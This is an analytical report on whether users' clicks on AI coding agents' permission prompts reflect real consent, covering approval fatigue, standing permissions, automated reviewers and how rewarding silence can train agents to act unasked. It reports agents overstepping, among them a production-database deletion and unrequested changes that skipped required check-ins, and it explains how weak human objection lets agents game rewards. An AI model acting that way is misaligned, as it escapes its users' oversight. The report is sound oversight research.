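Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment built for the study, knowing that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also ran the automated reviewer on the same commands. The published totals imply this breakdown:

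| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, and the reviewer blocked 89 per cent. Given the number of testers, the margin of error for the human rate runs from about 12 to 16 per cent. Testers refused about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat.

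People would have added little as a second check. Willison (2026) notes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the reviewer let 11 per cent of commands through. People refused only 5 per cent of those, compared with 15 per cent of the commands it blocked. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

These rates can be used to calculate how much evidence an approval click gives that a request is safe. Suppose that 5 per cent of requests are dangerous. The formula used earlier for silence then applies, with "dangerous" in place of "unwanted". In the middle column, users always approve safe commands (f = 0), and in the last column they refuse 3 per cent of them.

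| Point in the session | Dangerous commands refused (q) | Risk after approval, f = 0 | Risk after approval, f = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 13.6% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Early | about 17% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| After 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 4.8% | 4.9% |

An approval from these testers barely changes the risk, which was 5 per cent before anyone clicked. If the automated reviewer lets a command through, the risk falls to about 0.6 per cent on the same assumptions. A refusal is more informative than an approval, and with f at 3 per cent it raises the risk to about 19 per cent.

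In this study, Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers had no code of their own at stake, so they may have read less carefully than people do at work. On the other hand, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and people may miss subtler overreach more often. Anthropic calls the participants "professional testers" in its article but "developers" in the chart caption that Willison quotes, so it's hard to tell how closely they resembled the product's users.

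The drop from 17 to 5 per cent may also have more than one cause. Testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so they may be over-represented among the late answers. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random, or how many testers saw it late.

The reviewer's 89 per cent catch rate is hard to judge without knowing how many harmless commands it blocked, since a reviewer that blocked everything would catch every dangerous one. Anthropic doesn't give that figure for this experiment. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an earlier version, reports that the reviewer blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, though with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most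 of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. Anthropic concedes that, for someone who checks every action carefully, the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression".

### Approval rates in ordinary use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. In an earlier post, it reported 93 per cent. When the agent instead presents a plan and asks whether to go ahead, users reject the plan 39 per cent of the time.

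The figure for plans shows that users object when asked, but it doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully than commands. A plan is written in ordinary language and sets the direction of the whole task, which makes a fault easier to recognise and more worth correcting. Plans are probably also unwanted more often than commands, because the agent writes them while the request is still vague. Either a higher q or a higher b would produce more rejections.

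Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions with manual approval and in auto mode, using data from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged the sessions for review, and the accounts had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severity 7 meant harm such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of sessions in auto mode. The difference held at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

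Flagged sessions are not a random sample, and manual and auto mode sessions may have been flagged for different reasons. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 24 of which involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent even though the modes were equally safe. This could happen if the safety systems flagged sessions because the reviewer had blocked an attempt. Users may also have chosen manual approval for riskier work. On the other hand, auto mode lets the agent work for longer without stopping, which would give it more chances to do harm in each session. The comparison is consistent with manual approval being the weaker check, but the tester study is better evidence because people and the reviewer faced the same commands.

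### What developers report about reading requests

Developers' own accounts also suggest that many clicks follow little reading. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several descriptions of how they handle requests:

| Description | Share of 107 respondents |
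|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file named in the request | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

About a third (33.6 per cent) said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate, since people were describing themselves. The wording of the question also matters, since 70.1 per cent said they paid close attention to permissions in general, but only 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully.

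The interviews suggest why scrutiny declines. One person stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. A third complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and said this defeated the point of using an agent to save time. Attention also varied with the type of request. In the survey, 76.6 per cent said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 per cent at requests they didn't expect. An approval of a deletion may therefore be better evidence than an approval of a file read, even from the same user.

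How carefully developers review an agent's code is a poor guide to how carefully they answer its permission prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that hold passwords. They found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61 per cent among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 per cent among the rest, a difference that chance could explain. An auditor who sees thorough comments on an agent's code shouldn't assume that the same person read the prompts.

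Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. People who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more unreviewed approvals than others for six of the seven types of action. But developers who inspected an agent's changes line by line were less likely to approve four of the riskier types without close review.

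Both surveys collected self-reports from developers who volunteered, not from a random sample. An approval given "without close review" can also be a sensible decision about a familiar command. The surveys support the claim that developers approve many prompts with little scrutiny, but they don't show how many of those approvals allowed something unwanted.

### Reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. They classified 158 as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to support a decision. A few reports belong to both groups.

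Only the 31 reports directly concern the value of a click as evidence of approval, because in the 80 the user had turned the prompts off. Zhong and colleagues argue that users do this to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. If so, frequent prompts damage the record by leading some users to answer with less thought and others to stop answering.

The reports also show why a lack of later complaints can't confirm an earlier approval. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user had noticed the harm, about one in six involved a user who noticed late or not at all. Where they could tell whether the files were recoverable, 40 per cent of cases involved permanent loss. These figures cover only cases that someone thought worth reporting, so they don't measure the rate of harm per approved command. They probably over-represent dramatic losses and under-represent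 harm that nobody noticed.

### From security warnings to approval fatigue

Researchers studied the same problem long before coding agents existed. Hossain and colleagues trace it through several studies of security warnings. In 2010, Böhme and Köpsell found that people accept consent dialogs almost automatically when the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate. Felt and colleagues reported in 2012 that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permissions listed when they installed an app. *Habituation*, the weakening of a response to something repeated, is one likely cause of *approval fatigue*, the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many permission prompts.

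However, people don't ignore every warning. Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that the effectiveness of browser warnings depends strongly on their design. Browser warnings also appear because the software has detected something suspicious, whereas many agent prompts appear because a command belongs to a broad category. Agent prompts therefore give users more practice at approving harmless requests. Users can't always reduce the number of prompts. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found no way to approve actions in advance in ChatGPT's chat mode when those actions required approval.

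Reduced scrutiny may also be a reasonable response to experience. Someone who has no idea how common dangerous requests are, and then sees 50 harmless ones, might put the chance that the next is dangerous at about 1 in 52. Reading each of the 50 for ten seconds would have taken more than eight minutes and found nothing dangerous. If the work is easy to restore from a backup, skimming the next request can be the better use of time. But approving an unread request is no more informative when the user has calculated that reading isn't worthwhile than when the user is tired.

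Some experienced users may be shifting their attention from permission prompts to watching the agent work. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions, in which experienced users more often let the agent proceed without approving each step but also interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual. Such users may object by interrupting, so the lack of a refusal at a prompt is weaker evidence that they approve. Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more freedom compensated by reviewing individual actions more closely or using more safeguards, though they did not test whether those developers interrupted more.

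### When nearly every request is harmless

An approval rate of 97 per cent doesn't by itself show that people aren't reading. If 97 per cent of requests are harmless, users who read every word and never make a mistake will approve 97 per cent. Anthropic itself says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Very different situations produce the same rate:

| Requests that are unwanted (b) | Unwanted requests refused (q) | Wanted requests refused (f) | All requests approved | Approved requests that are unwanted |
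|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| 6% | 50% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| 22% | 13.6% | 0% | 97% | 20% |
| 5% | 3% | 3% | 97% | 5% |

Every approval is trustworthy in the first row, while in the last, users refuse at random, so an approval is no evidence that they wanted the request. The third row combines the 97 per cent with the testers' refusal rate, which would mean that 22 per cent of ordinary requests are unwanted. That seems high, although "unwanted" covers pointless commands as well as dangerous ones. More probably, real users refuse a larger share of unwanted requests than the testers did, or many of their refusals concern harmless commands.

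The experiment by Hossain and colleagues shows that people can approve most requests and still refuse unsafe ones far more often than harmless ones. Eighty volunteers each approved or denied 12 actions proposed by an agent, half of them unsafe. Twenty of the volunteers saw a conventional prompt with only a short description of the action. They approved 55.0 per cent of the unsafe requests and 91.7 per cent of the harmless ones, so q was 45 per cent and f was 8.3 per cent. If they answered requests from a real agent in the same way, and 5 per cent of those were unsafe, they would approve about 90 per cent overall. They would still refuse nearly half of the unsafe requests, though an observer who saw only the overall rate might call them careless. Each approval would lower the probability that the request was unsafe from 5 to about 3.1 per cent, a larger reduction than with Anthropic's testers.

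The volunteers refused far more often than Anthropic's testers, even though most of the unsafe requests they saw were unsafe only because of earlier steps that the conventional prompt didn't show. One explanation is that the volunteers expected unsafe requests. They had come to judge requests, half of which were unsafe on average, and they finished in about 20 minutes. Anthropic's testers had coding work to do and met a single dangerous command. Their situation is closer to ordinary product use, where unsafe requests are rare, and Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk under those conditions. Volunteers who saw more evidence approved fewer unsafe requests, so q also depends on how the prompt presents the action.

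### Data that would separate the two readings

To find out whether a high approval rate reflects harmless requests or reflexive clicking, a developer needs measurements on which the two explanations disagree:

| Measurement | Users read, and most requests are harmless | Users click through |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of planted dangerous commands | Far more common than refusals of harmless ones | About as common |
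| Expert audit of a random sample of approved requests | Finds almost nothing unwanted | Finds as much as in the requests as a whole |
| Time before the click | Longer for destructive or unfamiliar commands | Much the same for all |
| Asking users shortly afterwards what they allowed | They can describe the effect | They can't |

Anthropic's published data cover part of the first row. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, while real users refuse 3 per cent of all requests. If the two groups are comparable, the testers were not clicking entirely at random, but they were close to it late in a session, when they refused 5 per cent of dangerous commands. A better test would record how often the same people refuse harmless and dangerous commands during the same work.

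Both explanations can be partly true. If most requests are harmless and nobody reads them, an audit of the approvals would find few unwanted requests. The time before a click is the easiest of these measurements to collect, because many products could log it automatically. A one-second click does not necessarily mean that the user ignored the request, since they may have recognised a command they had run a hundred times.

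To test for fatigue, the developer can randomly assign each user to see a planted command early or late, and compare only users who answer at least 50 prompts, so that fast clickers don't make up more of the late group. If the true refusal rates are 17 per cent early and 5 per cent late, about 105 users in each group give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Repeating the late test after a break would help to distinguish tiredness from a settled belief that the prompts are harmless, because rest should restore attention only if users are tired.

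The developer will also have to repeat these measurements when the product changes. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans have started in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise. Manual prompts return when the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. These prompts come from an agent whose actions have been blocked repeatedly, so a larger share of its requests may be unwanted than when users approved 97 per cent of requests.

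## Turning past approvals into standing permission

To save users from answering the same request again and again, a developer can let one answer cover later actions too. The result is a *standing permission*: a rule, setting, memory or learned prediction that lets later actions run without a new request. In the booking-application session, the developer clicked "allow" once for a command that reinstalls the project's packages. An answer like that, or even the lack of one, can become permission for more in several ways:

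| Form | What it starts from | What it covers | How the user takes it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't ask again" | One click on one request | Requests that the product treats as the same | End the session or delete the stored rule |
| Allow-rule, such as "any command starting with python" | The user's expectations about a family of commands | Everything that fits the pattern | Edit the settings |
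| Predictor | Many past answers, perhaps from other users too | Requests that resemble those users allowed | Refuse until the prediction changes, or use a separate control if there is one |
| Memory entry, such as "user is fine with reinstalls" | The agent's summary of past events | Whatever the model later takes the sentence to mean | Find the note and delete it |
| Time-out | An unanswered request | One action, or more if the log counts it as an approval | Undo the action, if possible |

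Users knowingly grant the first two forms, so later actions that fit them are authorised even if the user dislikes the result. The other three depend on inferring that the user would agree, and even a correct inference is not the same as permission. A user who switches on a predictor may have authorised it to answer for them, but only for the kinds of request they understood it would handle.

### Rules that cover more than the user had in mind

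Even a rule that allows a single command can go wrong, because the rule matches the command's text, while the command's effect depends on the state of the computer. Reinstalling the packages may be harmless on Monday. But if a colleague edits the installed packages by hand on Wednesday, the same command destroys those edits on Thursday without prompting the user.

The longer a permission rule lasts, the greater the risk. Salerno and colleagues note that Copilot CLI and Codex distinguish a one-off approval from one that lasts for a session or longer. Unlike a session permission, which expires on its own, a stored rule stays in force until someone remembers to remove it.

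A pattern covers more than one command, and sometimes almost any command. A developer might allow any command starting with "python" so that the agent can run tests. But Python runs whatever code it receives, so the rule also allows a script that deletes a folder or uploads a password file.

According to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created an allow-rule for shell commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. It says 5 per cent allow any shell command, and another 43 per cent have rules for interpreters such as Python that are "essentially equivalent in practice". It's unclear whether these are shares of all active users, in which case nearly every user with a rule has a very broad one, or shares of users with a rule, in which case about a quarter of active users do.

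Other users skip the prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent had either used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25 per cent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 62 per cent includes anyone who clicked the option once, so it is weak evidence of how much they allowed.

These figures show that a log without refusals often comes from a user who had no prompts to refuse, but they don't measure harm. Some of the sessions may have run in an isolated environment with nothing valuable to damage, where prompts would add little. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2 per cent of respondents said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Anthropic also published the figures to support its decision to replace manual prompts by default.

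Standing permissions also tend to accumulate. Wang and colleagues describe "scope creep", in which each "always allow" or session-wide authorisation widens what the agent may do and no principled mechanism narrows it again. They cite a July 2025 incident in which Replit's agent deleted a live production database. They attribute the deletion to a configuration that gave the agent write access to production systems during a development task.

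A permission can also be broader than the task even when nobody approved it carelessly. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. The agent stayed within its permissions, so a check against the rules would have found no violation. The access was broader than the request because the user had set them separately.

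Claude Code's auto mode partly limits old allow-rules. It suspends those broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because they would otherwise let commands skip the automated reviewer. The rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Anthropic also specifies some actions that the reviewer should never approve, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To carry out such an action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

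### Notes in memory and questions nobody answers

A memory entry can widen a permission without any explicit rule. Suppose that after the one-second click, the agent writes "user is fine with reinstalling packages" in its notes. The note describes a general attitude, though the user only clicked once, and it leaves out the project, the command and how quickly the user answered. In a later session, the model may take the note to cover upgrading the packages, or reinstalling them on a shared server.

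When the note exists only as text in the model's input, no separate program checks how broadly the model interprets it. Wang and colleagues likewise note that enforcing natural-language instructions depends on the model complying with them. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Claude Code carried out two programming tasks with a cautious developer's preferences written into its instruction file. A language model acting as judge decided that four of the changes called for a check-in with the developer. Claude Code made two of those four without asking, although the file explicitly told it to have such changes reviewed. If a model can overlook a written restriction, a developer shouldn't assume that it will respect the unwritten limits of a permissive note.

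A safer note would record the event, such as "user allowed this reinstall command once, in this project, after one second". A later model could still misuse it, but a person reading it could see how little it supports. The user also has to know that the note exists. People can't object to an entry they don't know about, so a lack of objections doesn't confirm an old entry.

A time-out creates permission when nobody answers. It can work in two ways that look similar in a log but provide different evidence. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests are unwanted, the user is at the computer for half of them, and, when present, the user refuses 90 per cent of the unwanted requests and none of the others.

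- *The agent asks the user to allow or refuse, and proceeds after five minutes without an answer.* A user who is present answers either way, so all 500 unanswered requests come from times when the user was away. Of these, 25 are unwanted, or 5 per cent, the same share as before the agent asked.
- *The agent announces that it will proceed in five minutes unless the user says no.* A user who is present and agrees can stay silent. The agent meets silence 977.5 times on average, including 27.5 unwanted requests, which is 2.8 per cent.

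Silence provides some information in the second design because users who agree have no reason to reply. It can also count as consent, but only if the user has seen the announcement, and the user is away half the time.

A time-out that ends in a refusal avoids this problem but can leave an overnight task unfinished. The developer can lessen this drawback by having the agent keep the request open while it does other work. If the product proceeds after a time-out, the log should record "no answer" instead of "allowed". Otherwise, an agent working overnight could log many approvals while its user slept, and a predictor trained on the log would learn from them.

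### How predictors learn from past answers

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user's earlier answers about sharing data can predict later ones. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant that passes their data to tools, such as a travel-booking service. For each type of data, participants could choose "always share", "never share", or a one-time yes or no.

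Their predictor combines two methods:

1. *Collaborative filtering* compares users with one another. It represents each user and each request as a list of numbers, adjusted until users with similar answers have similar lists. It then scores a new request by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A high score means that this user would probably share.
2. A language model receives the user's past requests and answers, a description of their age, education and attitudes to privacy, and the most confident predictions from the first method. It predicts "allow" or "deny" and gives a confidence score.

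The past answers are only examples in the language model's input. The predictor never updates the model's weights, so the developer can change or remove the answers.

| Past queries with the user's answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.9% |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% |
| 4 to 16 | 85.1% |

Participants chose to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions used for these tests, so a program that always predicted sharing would be right 69 per cent of the time. The predictor did worse than that without any history and considerably better with it. It still wrongly predicted permission for 15.2 per cent of the refusals. When Wu and colleagues kept only high-confidence predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4 per cent, but these covered just 25.9 per cent of requests, and the user would have to answer the rest.

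Wu and colleagues trained and tested the predictor only on "always" and "never" answers, so these results cover only requests on which participants had already decided. Averaged over all domains, participants chose "always" for about 34 per cent of requests and "never" for about 11 per cent. For the rest, more than half, they wanted the assistant to ask again. A predictor trained without those answers can't learn when a user would prefer to be asked.

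An accurate prediction can also repeat a user's mistake. Some questions included data that the task didn't need. When participants believed such data was necessary, they shared it about 78 per cent of the time, and in 30 per cent of cases they chose "always". A predictor that reproduces these answers scores well, even though users might have refused if they had known the data was unnecessary.

Accuracy also varied widely between users and types of data. The predictor was right 49 per cent of the time for one person who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others, and 59.1 per cent of the time for payment details. Both figures are far below the average that a developer would probably quote.

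Still, the study had better data than a log of permission prompts. Wu and colleagues asked participants about privacy at the start and warned them with every question that the assistant might collect the wrong data. The participants also had no unfinished work that depended on their answers. Predicting those answers accurately doesn't show that a predictor trained on hurried clicks would learn what users want.

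Hedwig, the coding agent built by Shukla and colleagues, learns from decisions made during the work itself. It represents each proposed action with 13 numbers, which include the size of the change, how much of the project it could affect, and how often the developer has allowed or refused similar actions. A *logistic regression*, a simple model that turns a weighted sum into a probability, then decides how closely the developer should supervise. In its standard form, the model is

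p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

where x is the list of numbers describing the action, w is the list of weights, and p is the predicted probability of approval. After each answer y, which is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, training changes the weights to

w + η(y − p)x

where η is a small step size. If the model predicted an 80 per cent chance of approval, an approval moves the weights by 0.2ηx and a refusal moves them by 0.8ηx the other way. The weights settle when the predicted probability matches the share of approvals. The calculation is the same whether people approve because they like an action or because they didn't read the request.

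Hedwig starts from synthetic decisions that reflect its designers' expectations and keeps separate weights for each project. Depending on an action's score, it approves the action silently, approves it and adds a line to a summary, or stops to ask. Five approvals for a file of helper functions make it less likely to ask about that file in later sessions, while three refusals for a file that other programs depend on make it more likely to ask.

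Shukla and colleagues include several safeguards in Hedwig. Fixed restrictions take precedence over the learned score, and developers can view the preferences Hedwig has inferred and revoke one without losing the rest. Besides approval clicks, Hedwig records corrections, test results and how carefully the developer reviews changes. But it also infers that a developer wants fewer check-ins once they have approved at least 90 per cent of requests. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent on average, so a developer who approved at that rate would meet the threshold whether or not they read the requests.

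The evaluation doesn't address this problem, because the developers in it were invented. Shukla and colleagues trained Hedwig on 20 decisions by a "cautious" or a "permissive" character, repeated three times, then ran two tasks with a total of 11 changes. With the cautious history, Hedwig asked six times and covered all four changes that the judge model marked as needing a question. With the permissive history, it asked four times, although the judge model marked no changes as needing one. Different histories therefore produced different behaviour in one small test. An invented character's answers reflect its preferences by design, so the test could not show what happens when a tired person approves something they don't want.

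Wang and colleagues propose involving people more selectively. An automated filter would handle clear cases and pass uncertain ones to the user, with the amount of human involvement depending on the risk. They also call for research into how users make security decisions and for permissions that can narrow as well as widen. Their proposal is a research agenda and has not been tested, but it doesn't require the developer to assume that every past approval reflects a preference.

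### What eighteen approvals establish

A very simple learner shows how quickly clicks can become standing permission. It counts a user's approvals, a, and refusals, r, for one class of action, such as deleting temporary files. At first, it considers every approval probability from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely, which statisticians call a *uniform prior*. Its estimate of the probability that the user will approve the next request is

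(a + 1) / (a + r + 2)

The estimate starts at 50 per cent. The learner stops asking when the estimate reaches 95 per cent, which takes 18 straight approvals, since (18 + 1) / (18 + 2) = 0.95.

Suppose the user never wants this class of action but refuses it only 5 per cent of the time, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did with dangerous commands late in a session. If the refusals are independent, the chance of 18 straight approvals is 0.95¹⁸, or about 40 per cent. At the experiment's overall refusal rate of 13.6 per cent, the chance is 0.864¹⁸, or about 7 per cent.

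This learner can still stop asking after a refusal, but each refusal adds 19 to the number of approvals it needs. It stops after 37 approvals and one refusal, or 56 approvals and two refusals. At a 5 per cent refusal rate, it has about a 68 per cent chance of stopping within 100 prompts, and with unlimited prompts it is certain to stop eventually. At 13.6 per cent, the chance that it ever stops is only about 9 per cent.

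The learner has correctly estimated how often the user clicks "allow", but it has no estimate of how often the user wants the action. The streak is weak evidence of that unless users refuse unwanted requests much more often than wanted ones. Suppose users also refuse 3 per cent of the requests they want, perhaps because they misread them. A wanted class then has a 58 per cent chance of 18 straight approvals, against 40 per cent for an unwanted one. If 5 per cent of all classes are unwanted, about 3.5 per cent of those that pass on the first streak are unwanted.

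The number of approvals needed depends on how often users object. To lower the risk from 5 to 0.5 per cent, the learner would need about 113 straight approvals from users who refuse 5 per cent of unwanted and 3 per cent of wanted requests. It would need five from users with the same refusal rates as the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, who had little to do except judge requests. A learner that applies the same threshold to every user and action will therefore ask attentive users too often and inattentive ones too rarely.

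These calculations assume that refusals are independent. As with repeated silence, a run of approvals is much weaker evidence if users differ in how often they refuse. If 13.6 per cent of users always refuse the action and everyone else always approves it, the chance that a given user approves 18 times in a row rises from 7 to 86 per cent.

Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, habit or pressure to deliver, which is a reason to expect this kind of dependence. They conclude that repeated clicks on "allow" shouldn't by themselves count as evidence that the user wants the system to make the same decision in future. One of their interviewees had three hours to deliver something and didn't read any of the agent's output. That person's approvals during those hours all had the same cause, so a learner should not count them as separate judgements. Some users also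 don't want their answers generalised, and 22.4 per cent of the survey's respondents refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time.

Salerno and colleagues base this argument on interviews and self-reports. They did not test a predictor or measure how many approvals came from fatigue. A user who has allowed the same harmless file read 18 times may well be tired of the question and happy with the answer, and asking again would only annoy them. The danger is greatest where a mistaken permission does far more harm than a question, a difference the 95 per cent rule does not take into account. If a question takes ten seconds of the user's time and an unwanted reinstall takes ten minutes, asking is worthwhile when the risk is above 1 in 60, assuming the user would give the right answer. If the action could destroy eight hours of work, the threshold drops to 1 in 2,880.

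The estimate also depends on what the learner counts after it stops asking. Suppose the agent repeats the action 482 times without asking, and the learner records each uncontested run as another approval, bringing the total to 500. A user who then discovers the action would have to object 26 times before the estimate fell below 95 per cent. If the learner counted only answers to requests, a single objection would lower the estimate from 95 to 90.5 per cent, and the learner would start asking again. An explicit instruction to stop should end the permission immediately, whatever the count.

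### Whether experienced users watch less closely

People themselves also give an agent more latitude as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let every action run without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users with around 750 sessions. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5 per cent of *turns*, the periods in which the agent works before it stops, while more experienced users interrupted around 9 per cent.

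Anthropic interprets this as a shift in oversight from checking each action beforehand to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. Figures from its own staff fit this account. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But a language model judged which tasks had succeeded, and these employees know the product unusually well.

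The same figures are also consistent with a decline in oversight. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90 per cent of the agent's turns run without intervening. The user may have watched an uninterrupted turn and been satisfied with it, or may not have been watching. On Anthropic's public interface for developers, human involvement was also lower for the most complex work, at 67 per cent of tool calls, against 87 per cent for the simplest. Anthropic suggests that checking each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

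Interruptions aren't all objections, either. A model sorted 500,000 of them by reason:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

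The last three reasons don't imply that the agent did anything wrong, and impatience with a slow agent doesn't show that the user noticed a harmful action. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's defaults push new users towards approving each action. Experienced users may therefore have interrupted more for reasons unrelated to vigilance.

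The comparison may also be between different kinds of users. The data on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study in February 2026. To reach 750 sessions in that time, someone had to start about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the beginning. If so, some of the rise from 20 to over 40 per cent comes from lighter users dropping out of the data rather than from what users learned.

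The interruption rate alone can't show whether oversight got weaker, because it doesn't show which turns users interrupted. Suppose 5 per cent of turns contain something unwanted. A user who interrupts 9 per cent of turns at random stops about 9 per cent of the unwanted ones, while a user who interrupts just as often but watches for faults could stop all of them. To tell these users apart, a developer could plant test faults in automatically approved sessions and measure what share of them users stop in time.

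A user who sees an agent rewriting the wrong file can interrupt it and restore the old version. But a command that deletes a database or sends an email may finish before anyone can react, so monitoring cannot replace asking for approval first. Anthropic classified only 0.8 per cent of actions on its public interface as irreversible, so for most work monitoring could replace individual approvals if users actually do it. For irreversible actions, however, a standing permission removes the user's only chance to prevent the harm.

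## How sparse correction changes what a trained agent does without asking

Training can make an agent more likely to take some actions and less likely to ask first, without giving it standing permission to do so. According to one argument, this will happen when users rarely object and the developer rewards the agent for their silence.

### The argument in steps

Suppose a developer gives the agent a reward of 1 for every action that draws no objection and 0 for every action that draws one. As before, b is the probability that the action is unwanted and q is the objection rate. Suppose also that users never object to actions they want.

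1. *Silence earns the reward.* The agent gets 1 whether the user checked the work and liked it or never looked at it.
2. *The average reward is 1 − b × q.* An action loses its reward only if it is unwanted and the user also objects.
3. *Training favours actions with a small b × q.* This product is small if the action is seldom unwanted, but also if users seldom notice its faults.
4. *Users who object less supply weaker penalties.* If q halves for every action, the difference in reward between a mostly wanted action and a mostly unwanted one halves too.
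5. *The agent asks less and does more.* Stopping to ask has a cost, because it delays the work and some users complain about it. Once the expected penalty for acting unasked is smaller than that cost, training favours acting.

Given the reward, the second step follows by arithmetic, and the third describes what any reward-maximising algorithm does if it works well enough. The other steps depend on how the developer designs the reward and how users behave.

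Mistaken objections weaken the penalty further. If users object to wanted actions with probability f, the average reward becomes

1 − bq − (1 − b)f = 1 − f − b(q − f)

On average, an unwanted action earns less reward than a wanted one by an amount proportional to q − f, where q is the share of unwanted actions that users object to and f is the share of wanted actions that they object to. If both are 5 per cent, the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer actions that users want.

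### Faults that users seldom notice

An agent asked to repair a date function might edit only that function, or it might also tidy a shared configuration file that few people open. Suppose the outcomes are as follows:

| | Edit the function only | Tidy the shared file too |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted (b) | 2% | 10% |
| Objection rate (q) | 50% | 5% |
| Unwanted results in 1,000 runs | 20 | 100 |
| Objections in 1,000 runs | 10 | 5 |
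| Average reward | 0.990 | 0.995 |

Users want the wider action less often, yet it receives more reward. As training makes it more common, the number of complaints falls, so a developer who tracks them will see an improvement.

A difference of 0.005 is small compared with the variation between runs, so a developer would need about 4,700 runs of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. That is a lot for a laboratory study but not for a popular product. Jackson and colleagues, who train Cursor's Composer on live use, say that the objective is noisy and that progress takes large batches of data.

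### Users who stop looking

The same result can occur when users pay less attention, even if both kinds of fault are equally easy to notice. Suppose the narrower action is unwanted 2 per cent of the time and the wider one 10 per cent, and that finishing without stopping earns an extra 0.01. The developer need not add this bonus deliberately, because complaints about one in every hundred questions would have the same effect.

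The narrower action now earns 1 − 0.02q and the wider one 1.01 − 0.10q. They are equal when 0.08q = 0.01, or q = 12.5 per cent.

| Objection rate q | Narrower action | Wider action | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9900 | 0.9600 | Narrower |
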